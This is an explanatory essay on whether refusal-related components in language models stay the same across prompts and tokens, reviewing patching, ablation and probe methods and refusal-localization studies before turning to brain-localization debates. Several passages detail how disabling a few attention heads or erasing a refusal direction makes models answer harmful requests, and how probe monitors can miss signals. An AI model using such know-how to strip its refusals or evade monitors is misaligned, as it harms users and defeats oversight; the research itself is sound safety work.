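# Do the safety-relevant components of a language model stay the same across inputs and tokens?

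## How parts of a language model are located and tested

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by the computations inside it. It usually studies large language models, which developers train first to predict the next piece of a text and then to follow instructions. Part of the later training is meant to make the model refuse unsafe requests, such as a request for help with a crime. Researchers looking for the parts of the model that produce these refusals have reported a few attention heads, some neurons and certain directions in the model's internal activity. Others want to protect these parts, strengthen them, or monitor them while the model runs.

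How well that can work depends on whether the findings hold for other prompts and at other points in the text. Researchers usually score a model's parts once, on a fixed set of prompts and at one chosen place in the text. In use, a model receives requests that nobody tested, and its answers can be hundreds of words long. The same parts may be responsible for its behavior there, or different parts may be, or other parts may compensate when someone removes the first ones. To judge the evidence, a reader needs to know how a language model produces an answer and what the standard experiments can establish.

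### From a request to a reply

Suppose a user types "Write a threatening letter to my neighbour" and the model answers "I can't help with that." Before the model runs, software splits the request into tokens (words or fragments of words) and adds a few formatting tokens, including one that marks the start of the model's turn. Each token becomes a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the 32-layer model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, each vector contains 4,096 numbers.

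That vector is the first state of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every component reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. At any depth, its value is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added.

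A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has two main sorts of component in each layer. Attention heads move information between positions. A head working at the last position of the request can pick up what the stream holds at "threatening" and add a transformed copy of it to the stream at the last position. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, a head's output at position $i$ is

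$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix that training has fixed. The other sort of component, the MLP or feed-forward block, is a bank of neurons that transforms the stream at a single position. As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out, it handles each position independently, so whatever the last position holds about earlier words must have arrived through attention heads.

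After the final layer, another fixed matrix, $W_U$, turns the stream at the last position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Because each component only ever added to the stream, the scores split into a sum:

$$\text{logits} = x_n W_U + \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{output})\, W_U + \sum_{\text{MLP blocks}} (\text{output})\, W_U$$

Here $x_n$ is the starting vector of the last token. The sum lets us compare a given head's contribution to "I", which opens the refusal, with its contribution to "Dear", which would open the letter. It separates out only direct contributions, so it doesn't show how much a head matters by changing the inputs to later components.

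Researchers tend to look at the last position because, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* explains, it is the only one with access to the whole input. Each position can attend only to itself and to earlier ones. In the example, the last position would typically be a formatting token just before the reply.

A forward pass is one run through all the layers, and it yields one token. The model produces "I", the software appends it to the text, and a new forward pass yields the next token, so a reply of 300 tokens takes 300 passes. The weights, which are the numbers fixed by training, are identical in every pass, while the activations, which are the numbers the components compute, are new at every position. The phrase "the same component" is therefore ambiguous, because a component with fixed weights can do different things at different tokens. In the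 formula for a head, $W_{OV}$ is fixed, but the attention shares and the stream both change with the token. A head might carry over "threatening" from the request at the start of the reply, carry over the model's own "can't" a few tokens later, and have nothing to do with refusing a hundred tokens after that. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, reports that single neurons and single attention heads often respond to several unrelated things. A label like "refusal head" therefore describes what a head did under certain conditions, and researchers have to check whether it does the same under others.

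### Circuits and activation patching

A circuit is a small set of components, together with their connections, that researchers credit with producing a given behaviour. In the textbook example, a grammar task, a model is given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers traced this behaviour in the small model GPT-2 to a circuit in which certain heads copy the right name to the last position. In the usual procedure, as Sharkey and colleagues describe it, researchers choose a task and a dataset, divide the network into components, find the ones that matter for the task, and then guess what each one does and test the guess. Finally, they check how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole model's behaviour (faithfulness), whether it includes unnecessary parts (minimality), and whether it leaves out parts that matter (completeness).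 These checks all depend on the chosen task and dataset.

Activation patching is the main tool for finding the parts of a model that matter. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on a second prompt that differs only in the landmark, "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved Louvre value, lets all later layers recompute, and measures how far the scores shift from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows where the model handles the landmark.

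The components that patching finds depend on the choice of the second prompt. If the second prompt were an Italian version of the same sentence, patching would locate the components that track the language, but it could miss those that recall the city, because both prompts use them in the same way. For refusal, one might pair the threatening letter with "Write a friendly letter to my neighbour" and measure the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Dear". That experiment would find components sensitive to the difference between a threat and a friendly note. It would not show whether those components also respond to a request for stolen passwords. Heimersheim and Nanda state explicitly that a patching result holds only for the distribution of prompts used in the experiment.

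### The gradient shortcut

Patching is slow. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, which means 1,024 patched runs for each prompt, and neurons are far more numerous than heads. Most large searches therefore use an estimate, attribution patching. Write $a$ for a component's activation on one prompt, $a + \delta$ for its activation on the other, and $M$ for the score of interest. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the two methods side by side:

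$$\text{patching: } \Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a) \qquad\qquad \text{estimate: } \hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ measures how fast the score changes as the activation starts to move. Multiplying it by the full difference $\delta$ assumes that the score keeps changing at that rate across the whole difference. The advantage of this method is that a single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all components at once.

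The assumption often fails. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which introduced a version of the method for connections between components, found only a weak correlation between estimated and measured effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the estimates were about twice as large. *AtP* (2024) identified two kinds of failure in which the estimate misses components that matter. One occurs when attention is saturated. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change to its input has almost no effect and the gradient is close to zero, even though swapping in the other prompt's activation would move its attention to another token. For safety work, such misses are worse than false alarms, because an overlooked component may sustain a behaviour after an engineer has removed the others.

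Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the change $\delta$ in the patched component. The error's leading term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score and depends on everything downstream of the component. Across three model families, this network-wide curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so earlier corrections based only on the component could not have worked well. Their correction computes the leading term directly, using one more backward pass.

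The errors also follow a pattern. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt within one task, so they could measure a few prompts exactly and use the results to correct the rest. In one GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the error. On a factual completion task, the correction cut the error in average effects by 75% to 79%. The shortcut is therefore getting better, and poor estimates alone are not a strong reason to dismiss localization. But Zhang and colleagues note that even accurate scores for single components do not guarantee that the components together form a faithful circuit. Even perfect scores on one task's prompts also would not show what happens on another's.

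### Removing a component

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and seeing what changes. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input, which makes it a form of activation patching.

Zero ablation and mean ablation can give different results. Suppose a head adds much the same vector to the residual stream on every input, and later layers depend on it. Zeroing the head removes that constant and disrupts the later layers, whereas mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only what varies with the input. If refusals disappear after a zero ablation, the head may have carried information about harm, or the ablation may have broken the model. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for such experiments, classes zero ablation as outside the normal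 range of activations by construction, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching between matched prompts in most situations.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can measure and change every variable in a deep learning model with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain, an economy or the weather. The difficulty is knowing what to conclude when changing a variable does or doesn't affect the model's output.

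*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment on BERT, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Researchers removed the heads one at a time and found that most removals had little effect. The heads involved may still be important because, as Kadem and Zheng explain, the effect of removing one head often depends on which others are present. If two heads perform the same function, removing either one changes little, but removing both changes a lot.

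A component is necessary if the behaviour breaks without it, and sufficient if it can restore the behaviour in a run that otherwise lacks it. Patching can test both, depending on its direction. To test necessity, the experimenter puts an activation from the contrasting prompt into a run that shows the behaviour. To test sufficiency, the experimenter puts an activation from the run that shows the behaviour into a run that does not. Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to show how much the answers can differ. In one, an output component needs both A and B, while in the other, either one is enough.

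| Circuit | Disrupt A alone | Restore A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Output needs A and B | Behaviour breaks: A is necessary | Behaviour stays absent: A is not sufficient |
| Output needs A or B | Behaviour survives: A is not necessary | Behaviour returns: A is sufficient |

Disrupting components only one at a time reveals every part of an "and" circuit, which needs all its parts to work, but misses both components in an "or" circuit where either A or B is enough. Real models contain something like "or" circuits, including backup heads that become active only after the usual ones are damaged, which is a form of self-repair.

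Sufficiency tests are also limited, because a component can pass one while still depending on others. In another toy example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the next position and a later neuron that turns the combination into "Prize". Restoring the neuron's activation alone brings back the answer because that activation already includes the head's contribution, but in an ordinary run the neuron could not produce the answer without the head.

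### Probes

Unlike patching and ablation, a probe reads the model without changing it. To build one, a researcher runs the model on examples with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, saves the activations at some layer and position, and trains a small classifier to predict the label from them. The simplest kind computes $w \cdot x + b$ from the activation vector $x$ and classifies the request as harmful when the result passes a threshold. The vector $w$ is a direction in the model's activation space that separates the two classes in the training examples.

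High probe accuracy shows that the information is present, at least when the probe is simple. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains why it does not show that the model uses the information. The probe may be detecting something that only correlates with the property, and even if it detects the property itself, later layers may never use it. A powerful enough probe can also score well by fitting noise.

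In experiments, the features a probe relies on can differ from those that affect a model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) decomposed a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into finer features. The features that weighed most in the probe and those that most affected the model's behaviour overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating features important to both the probe and the behaviour flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random features. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. It found that a probe could read the count from some final-layer activations that had no effect on the answer, while some middle-layer activations could flip the answer even though probes recovered little from them.

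### The argument to be tested

With these tools in hand, the reasoning that leads from a located component to a safety measure can be set out in four premises:

1. Attribution, the scoring of components by their contribution to an output, finds the components that cause the safe behaviour in the sample.
2. Nothing else in the model would do their job if they were gone.
3. They do the same job on other inputs.
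4. They do the same job at other tokens.

Therefore acting on these components controls the behaviour, and watching them reveals it.

Patching components on the sampled inputs tests whether they causally affect the behaviour, but little else. Ablating one component at a time gives some evidence about whether another can substitute for it. However, as the "or" circuit shows, a redundant component can look useless, and even when the behaviour weakens, other components may have partly compensated. Testing whether the findings hold for other inputs and tokens requires running the experiments on them. Researchers who use static attribution skip that step. They score components once, on fixed inputs and positions, and treat the result as a lasting property of the component.

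Different safety measures depend on different parts of the argument. Removing the components that produce a behaviour, such as a model's tendency to deceive its users, eliminates that behaviour only if the no-substitute premise holds. If another component can take over, the tendency survives in a part of the model that nobody has marked as suspect. Strengthening a behaviour requires only components whose extra output is enough to bring it about, so backups do no harm. For refusal, backups even help, because they make the safeguard harder to remove.

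A monitor, a system that watches a running model and flags dangerous content or behaviour, needs a readable signal wherever the behaviour occurs. The signal need not be necessary for the behaviour, or even cause it. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of features that recognize deception and mechanisms that cause it. These may be hard to tell apart, but a method that flags both still helps to catch the mechanisms that cause deception. Such monitors are also practical because, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) observes, small probes take few resources to retrain and are easy to add to a model that keeps changing.

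*Lagged Coupling* (2026) offers direct evidence that a probe can read a property along a direction that does not steer the model. The paper followed models through training and found that probes could read the property under study almost perfectly by training step 1,000, at every model size. Pushing the model along the probes' directions had no effect in 43 of 48 test conditions and did significant harm in four. The paper warns against safety cases that measure how well a probe reads and then assume that the same direction can control the model.

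A monitor doesn't need to read a cause of the model's behavior, but it still depends on the signal it reads staying the same across inputs and tokens. A probe that learned to detect violent vocabulary may score perfectly on a test set of violent requests and miss a politely worded fraud, which is why Sharkey and colleagues want researchers to validate probes on data unlike the training data. Substitution can also make a monitor fail if it happens in ordinary use. If one head carries the signal for some requests and a different head carries it for others, a probe that reads only the first head will miss the requests handled by the second. A probe on the residual stream after both heads is more likely to detect the signal in either case, because both heads add to that stream.

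## The evidence that refusal depends on a few components

Attribution finds parts of a model that cause refusals on the prompts researchers used. This is the first of the four premises and the one with the most evidence. Since 2024, several groups have interfered with small parts of chat models and seen refusals of harmful requests fall sharply. The groups used different methods on different models, and they agree on roughly where refusal comes from but much less on how few parts cause it.

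### The refusal direction

Much of the later work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal in the residual stream rather than in individual components. They compared the stream's average state on harmful requests with its average state on harmless ones. The difference between the two averages is a refusal direction, which separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. On the prompts tested, one direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal, although the stream has thousands of dimensions.

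However, this result identifies a direction rather than specific components. Any attention head or MLP block could be writing along that direction, and the result doesn't show which ones do.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two of the later studies that found more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, any of which can cause refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a harmfulness direction, read at the request itself, from a refusal direction, read at the tokens just after it. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) suppress the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

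*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety, for lack of ability and for vague requests. The directions differed, though related kinds had closer directions, and steering the model along them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. A finer analysis found a core of features shared across the kinds, plus others specific to each. The single direction probably captures that core, so it is reasonable to look for a limited set of components that write that direction.

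### Scoring attention heads with Ships and Sahara

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, asked which attention heads refusal depends on. Their score, Ships (short for Safety Head Important Score), compares the model's output with and without a given head:

$$\text{Ships}(q, h) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(q;\theta)\,\big\|\,p(q;\theta\setminus h)\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

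Here $q$ is a harmful request, $\theta$ is the intact model, $\theta\setminus h$ is the model with head $h$ disabled, and $p$ gives the probability of each possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In a simplified version of the threatening letter example, the reply can only open with "I" or "Dear", and the intact model gives "I" a probability of 0.9. If disabling a head lowers that probability to 0.2, the head's score is about 1.15. If disabling another head lowers it only to 0.88, that head scores about 0.002 and looks irrelevant.

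The score measures how much the output changes when a head is removed, but not in which direction. A head whose removal produces gibberish can therefore score as highly as one whose removal makes the model comply. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals of different requests are much alike, so a change from the usual refusal most likely moves the output towards an answer.

They tested this on harmful requests from three public datasets. For each request, they disabled the head with the highest score and generated a reply of up to 128 tokens. In Llama-2-7b-chat, a chat model from Meta, the share of requests that the model answered rose from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7b-v1.5, which has the same base model, it rose from 27% to 55%. One head makes up about 0.006% of Llama's parameters.

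A head that matters for one request may not matter for the next, so Zhou and colleagues extended the score to a whole dataset. They record the activations of the top layer for every harmful request and stack them into a matrix. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, extracts the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the matrix, and these patterns span a subspace. Doing the same with a head disabled gives another subspace. The score is the sum of the principal angles between the two:

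$$\text{Ships}(Q, h) = \sum_{r} \cos^{-1}\sigma_r\big(U_\theta^{\top} U_h\big)$$

Here $Q$ is the dataset, $\sigma_r$ is the $r$-th singular value, and the columns of $U_\theta$ are the leading patterns in the intact model. The columns of $U_h$ are the leading patterns in the model with the head disabled. Principal angles generalize the angle between two lines to planes and larger subspaces. For example, the floor and a wall of a room share the line where they meet, so one principal angle is zero. They are otherwise perpendicular, so the other is 90 degrees. If all the angles are near zero after a head is disabled, the head has little influence on how the model represents the requests.

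Sahara, a search for groups of heads, applies this score repeatedly. It picks the head that changes the representation most when disabled, keeps that head disabled, and looks for the next head that adds most to the change. The groups rarely exceed five heads. Because the search adds one head at a time, it can miss both heads of an "or" circuit, where either head is enough to produce the effect.

With three heads disabled, or about 0.018% of the parameters, Llama answered roughly 72% of harmful requests. Disabling larger groups had less effect because the model began to produce nonsense, which the researchers did not count as an answer. When they disabled each of Llama's 1,024 heads in turn, most made no noticeable difference, and the few that did were the same on two datasets. Disabling the important heads barely lowered the model's scores on standard tests of reading and reasoning, so it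 did not stop refusing merely because it was broken. This is probably the strongest evidence that refusal can depend on very few components, and *SafeSeek* (2026), a later method for finding safety circuits, cites Sahara as showing this.

### What the head scores leave out

Ships is a clear case of static attribution. Each score comes from a fixed request and a single forward pass, so it covers only the first token of the reply. It can't distinguish a refusal that begins "I can't help with that" from a compliant reply that begins "I suggest starting with his name", because both start with "I". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that judging safety requires full replies, but they estimate that scoring every head that way would take about 850 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 6 for their method. The replies they did generate show that the chosen heads matter at some point, but not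 at which tokens, because the team disabled the heads throughout each reply.

The researchers presented each request either alone or between the plain labels "Query" and "Answer". They left out system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation, because these add protection. In their tests, two base models with no safety training refused nearly all harmful requests when given suitable instructions and a few examples. Omitting system prompts is a sensible way to isolate what the weights contribute, but the scores may not describe a deployed model, which usually runs with a system prompt.

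Zhou and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a list that includes "I cannot" and "However", and they discarded very short or repetitive replies. The 0.64 is therefore the share of replies that passed this filter, which may differ from the share a human reader would call harmful.

A more serious problem is that the result depends on how one disables a head. Zhou and colleagues tried two methods. The first makes the head give equal weight to every token it can attend to. The second keeps the attention pattern but shrinks the head's output almost to zero. The table shows the rise in the share of harmful requests answered, averaged over groups of one to five heads that they chose using a whole dataset.

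| Model and dataset | Attention flattened | Output shrunk |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, Malicious Instruct | +0.68 | +0.02 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, Jailbreakbench | +0.63 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5, Malicious Instruct | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Vicuna-7b-v1.5, Jailbreakbench | +0.33 | +0.08 |

In Llama, the two methods' top ten heads also overlap little, so a head can look crucial under one method and unimportant under the other. When the researchers chose heads separately for each request, the gap narrowed but did not close.

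Zhou and colleagues conclude that these heads matter because they pick out the harmful content, which a head with flattened attention can no longer do. They suspect that redundancy elsewhere in the model hides the importance of some heads when their output is shrunk. Another possible reading is that flattened attention stops refusals by adding a misleading signal rather than by removing a needed one. Shrinking the output comes closer to removing the head, whereas a head with flattened attention still writes an average over all tokens to the stream, which later layers would rarely receive in normal use. The experiments don't settle which reading is right. If redundancy is the explanation, other components are compensating for the lost head, which counts against the no-substitute premise. If the misleading signal is the explanation, the model may not have needed the head in the first place.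 The jump from 0.04 to 0.64 came from flattened attention, so it shows that interfering with a single head can stop many refusals, but not that refusal fails without that head.

### From detecting harm to refusing

*From Detection to Refusal* (Chu, Sun and Weng, 2026) describes three stages by which components combine to produce a refusal in six chat models. Using pairs of requests that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and "model", it defines harmful detection heads as the attention heads that shift attention most strongly to that word when it is harmful. Refusal heads and safety neurons are those whose output, averaged over the reply, points most strongly along a refusal direction. Zeroing the detection heads weakened the contribution of the refusal heads, and zeroing the safety neurons weakened it more, so the refusal heads depend on the output of earlier components.

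*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) presents evidence that detecting sensitive content doesn't determine how a model responds. In four models, probes recognized politically sensitive prompts with 94% to 99% accuracy, yet one model answered mostly with propaganda and another mostly with accurate information. To find the components that connect detection to refusal, Frank tested Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B on matched pairs of sensitive and harmless prompts. The pairs covered Chinese political censorship and harmful requests.

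In each model, Frank found a "gate", an attention head in the middle layers that helps start the push towards refusal, and later "amplifier" heads that strengthen that push. In Qwen, the gate attends to the sensitive words, while the amplifiers attend mostly to formatting tokens. Disabling the gate weakened five of the six later heads tested in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma.

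Common methods can miss the gate. When Frank ranked Qwen's 1,152 attention heads by their direct contribution to the logits, the gate came 292nd. It stood out only when Frank swapped activations between paired prompts. Frank ran that test on only the ten heads that had passed earlier screening, so one of the untested heads could be a better candidate.

The gate's effect is also small. Each sensitive prompt is paired with a harmless one, and the harmless prompt's ordinary answer is less likely after the sensitive prompt. Frank measured how much of that gap each head accounts for. In Qwen, replacing the gate's activation with the one from the harmless prompt closed 1.13% of the gap, and the reverse swap reproduced 0.34% of it. The figures were 3.37% and 3.31% in Phi, and 8.45% and 1.34% in Gemma. None of 10,000 random relabellings of the Qwen data produced an effect as large, so it is real,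 but most of the gap comes from other parts of the model.

The effect on actual replies was similar. Human annotators labelled 33 Phi replies in each of several conditions:

| Heads disabled in Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate alone | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 of 33 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |

Ten heads are a small fraction of the model, so the Phi result supports the premise. But disabling the gate, the only head that Frank tested alone on replies, made almost no difference, whereas disabling one head in Llama 2 stopped many refusals. In Gemma, disabling a broad group of heads left 29 of 30 refusals in place, according to an automated count. These results could differ from those of Zhou and colleagues because of the models, the way Zhou and colleagues chose the heads, or their flattening of attention. Nobody has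 yet compared the two approaches on the same model.

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, started from the refusal direction and asked which components write it. They counted each attention block and each MLP block as one component in Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small-3.2. They removed only the part of a block's output that lies along the refusal direction, rather than switching the whole block off. They then reduced the set of treated blocks for as long as the effect on refusals persisted.

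Treating 28% to 48% of the blocks before the chosen layer produced 88% to 101% of the effect of erasing the direction from the stream itself. The researchers measured this on 512 prompts they had not used in the search. When they varied the stopping rule and the order of removal, a core of 8 to 12 blocks remained each time.

This is sparse compared with all the blocks, but it is far more than a few heads, since a single attention block can contain 32 heads and an MLP block thousands of neurons. The result may help explain Frank's failure in Gemma. Frank disabled only heads, whereas Siu and colleagues needed nearly half of the earlier blocks in that model, including MLP blocks.

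Siu and colleagues also treated only the blocks they had left out. In Gemma and Phi this produced almost no harmful answers (1.6% and 3.3%), which suggests that the chosen set carries the signal. The figure was 17.8% in Mistral and 34.6% in Qwen, so those two models seem to have some of the signal in other blocks as well. The researchers leave open whether the difference between models comes from their architecture, training or size.

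Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, covered far more models, 18 pairs of base models and their instruction-trained versions from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They measured separately how well a probe can read harmfulness from a block's output and how far that output moves the model towards refusing. For the second measurement, they converted the stream $x$ into logits $z(x)$ at any depth and compared a set $R$ of tokens typical of refusals with a set $C$ typical of compliance:

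$$E(x) = \log\sum_{r\in R} e^{z_r(x)} - \log\sum_{c\in C} e^{z_c(x)}$$

A block's refusal writing is the change in $E$ when the block's output is added to the residual stream. The part that responds to harm is the average change on harmful prompts minus the average change on harmless ones.

Harmfulness was easier to read from attention than from MLP blocks in all 36 models, with the largest gap in early layers. Refusal writing came mainly from the MLP blocks, and it rose with training in all 18 pairs of base and trained models. The median share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of the network went from 23% in base models to 64% after training. Probes detected harmfulness no better after training than before, so safety training seems mostly to connect an existing ability to recognize harm to a refusal. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that the safety-trained Llama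 2 chat model stayed nearly as safe when they replaced its attention weights with the base model's.

Weng and colleagues also ran a causal test of the link between attention and MLP blocks. They copied attention outputs from a harmful prompt into the run on a matched harmless one, which made the model more inclined to refuse. Then they restored the original outputs of selected later MLP blocks. In Qwen3-8B, copying the attention outputs raised refusals of harmless prompts from 11 to 39 out of 100, and restoring the MLP outputs lowered them to 14. In Gemma4-12B, refusals rose from 14 to 58, then fell to 16. Restoring attention blocks at the same depths did much less to undo the shift in $E$, and in two of the three models tested it increased the shift. The link was weak in Qwen3.5-9B, where restoring the MLP blocks removed under a fifth of the shift.

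However, randomly chosen later MLP blocks also undid part of the shift. In Gemma4-12B, they removed 74% to 84% of it, nearly as much as the selected blocks (82% to 87%). In Qwen3-8B, they removed only about 30%, compared with 65% to 69% for the selected blocks. At least in Gemma, many blocks seem to contribute to the shift, which makes it hard to justify a short list of "refusal MLPs" for that model.

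These studies agree well on the order of events. Attention in the early and middle layers detects the harmful content, and later components turn it into a refusal. In Phi-4-mini, one of the only two attention blocks that Siu and colleagues kept is in the same layer as Frank's gate, even though the two studies used different methods. The studies seem to disagree about the MLP blocks, since Siu and colleagues found that attention makes the largest individual contributions to the refusal direction, while MLP contributions are smaller and more spread out. This is probably because Siu and colleagues examined only about the first half of each network, and the MLP writing that Weng and colleagues measured occurs mostly in the last quarter.

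### Encoding a property and using it

A probe can read information that a model doesn't use, and this also affects how researchers rank attention heads. The most detailed comparison of what probes read and what models use is in *Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026), which is not about safety. It examined how seven language models represent time horizons, such as this afternoon or ten years from now.

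One study scored every attention head in seven models on how well it encoded the prompt's time horizon and how much the model used it. The encoding scores included how accurately a probe could read the horizon from the head's output. The use scores came from ablating the head, or patching in its activation from a prompt with a different horizon, and recording how far the model's output shifted. Probe accuracy had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.31 with the two measures of use. When the prompts stated the horizon outright, the ten heads with the highest probe accuracy and the ten with the largest patching effect had no heads in common in six of the models, and one in the seventh.

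The two measures of use did not always agree with each other either. Within the Qwen3 family, the correlation between them fell steadily as the models grew:

| Parameters | Correlation between patching and ablation |
|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.56 |
| 4 billion | 0.46 |
| 8 billion | 0.38 |
| 14 billion | 0.23 |

Gupta and Shenk suggest that larger models spread the work over more heads, some of them redundant, so testing a single head doesn't capture it. Four models from one family are weak evidence for a general trend, and results from other families are mixed. The correlation was 0.52 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and slightly negative in Pythia-12B, which also distinguished poorly between short and long horizons.

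There are signs that refusal behaves like time horizons. Frank's gate ranked low by direct contribution but still influenced later heads. In all four pairs of smaller and larger models of the same generation that Frank compared, the strongest single head had less effect in the larger model. If that continues, methods that worked on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 will find less and less in bigger models, even where refusal still has an identifiable source. How to interpret the safety studies also depends on which kind of score they used. Ships measures what changes when a head is disabled. Chu and colleagues chose their detection heads by where those heads attend, which is evidence of encoding, and needed separate ablations to show that later components use what the heads detect.

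## Localization and degeneracy in the study of the brain

If a large model spreads a function over many heads, testing one head at a time will miss most of it. Neuroscientists have faced this problem for two centuries, and their methods resemble those of interpretability research. They record activity in a part of the brain, stimulate that part, or study what a person can no longer do after an injury to it. They debate functional localization, the claim that an identifiable part of a system carries out a function.

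*Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska, 2025) traces the two extreme positions on localization to the beginnings of the debate. Franz Joseph Gall divided the cortex, the brain's outer layer, into organs for 27 mental faculties, such as wit and love of offspring, and linked them to bumps on the head. Marie Jean Pierre Flourens held that every area contributes to every kind of function, a view called equipotentialism. Hardly anyone defends either position now, but researchers still disagree about how specialized the parts of the brain are, and for which functions.

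### The case for specialized regions

In 1861 the French surgeon Paul Broca examined a patient named Leborgne, who could say little except "tan" but seemed to understand what people said to him. After Leborgne died, Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe. A second patient with very little speech had damage in a similar place. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients with damage further back, in the left temporal lobe, who spoke fluently but made little sense and had trouble understanding others.

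A single kind of patient is weak evidence that two abilities are separate, because one ability might be harder than the other. If speaking is harder than understanding, any large enough injury would affect speech first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one patient loses ability A and keeps B while another loses B and keeps A. Differences in difficulty can't easily explain both patients. For example, some people with brain injuries can't recognize familiar faces but can still name everyday objects. In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described a man, C.K., who struggled to identify objects but recognized faces well, so recognizing faces is not just a difficult case of recognizing objects.

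A double dissociation still does not prove that each ability has its own part of the brain. In 1995 David Plaut analysed an artificial neural network that pronounced written words by way of their meaning. Damage in one place mainly impaired abstract words, and damage in another mainly impaired concrete ones, although the network had no separate component for either kind. The result shows that two tasks can depend on the same system in different ways and so break down separately. Similarly, if removing one attention head from a language model weakened refusals of violent requests and removing another weakened refusals of fraud, both kinds of refusal could still depend on the same system.

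Nancy Kanwisher is the best-known modern defender of specialized brain regions. In 1997 she and her colleagues used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, to compare responses to faces and to common objects. In 12 of 15 participants, they found a patch on the underside of the brain that was more active for faces. This showed only a correlation, but in 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues tested for a causal role by passing a weak current through electrodes over face-selective areas in an awake patient. Faces looked distorted to him, while objects changed little.

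Evelina Fedorenko has made a similar case for language. In a 2011 study with Michael Behr and Kanwisher, she first located each participant's language areas by comparing responses to sentences with responses to lists of made-up words. She then tested the same areas on other tasks, including arithmetic, working memory and music, and most of these areas responded little. This second step supports the claim that the areas are specialized for language. An attribution study that ranks a model's components on only one task leaves out this step.

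Fedorenko argues that the brain has a network specialized for language, but even she describes it as spread across the left frontal and temporal lobes rather than confined to one spot. Such specialization is compatible with many parts sharing the work.

### The case for widespread effects

Karl Lashley spent decades looking for the place where a rat's brain stores what it has learned. In experiments he published in 1929, he trained rats to run mazes and removed different amounts of cortex from different places. The rats' performance depended mainly on how much cortex he removed, and much less on where he removed it. Walter Hunter objected soon afterwards that a rat can find its way by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements. A larger lesion would impair more of these senses, so the results did not show that all parts of the cortex do the same work.

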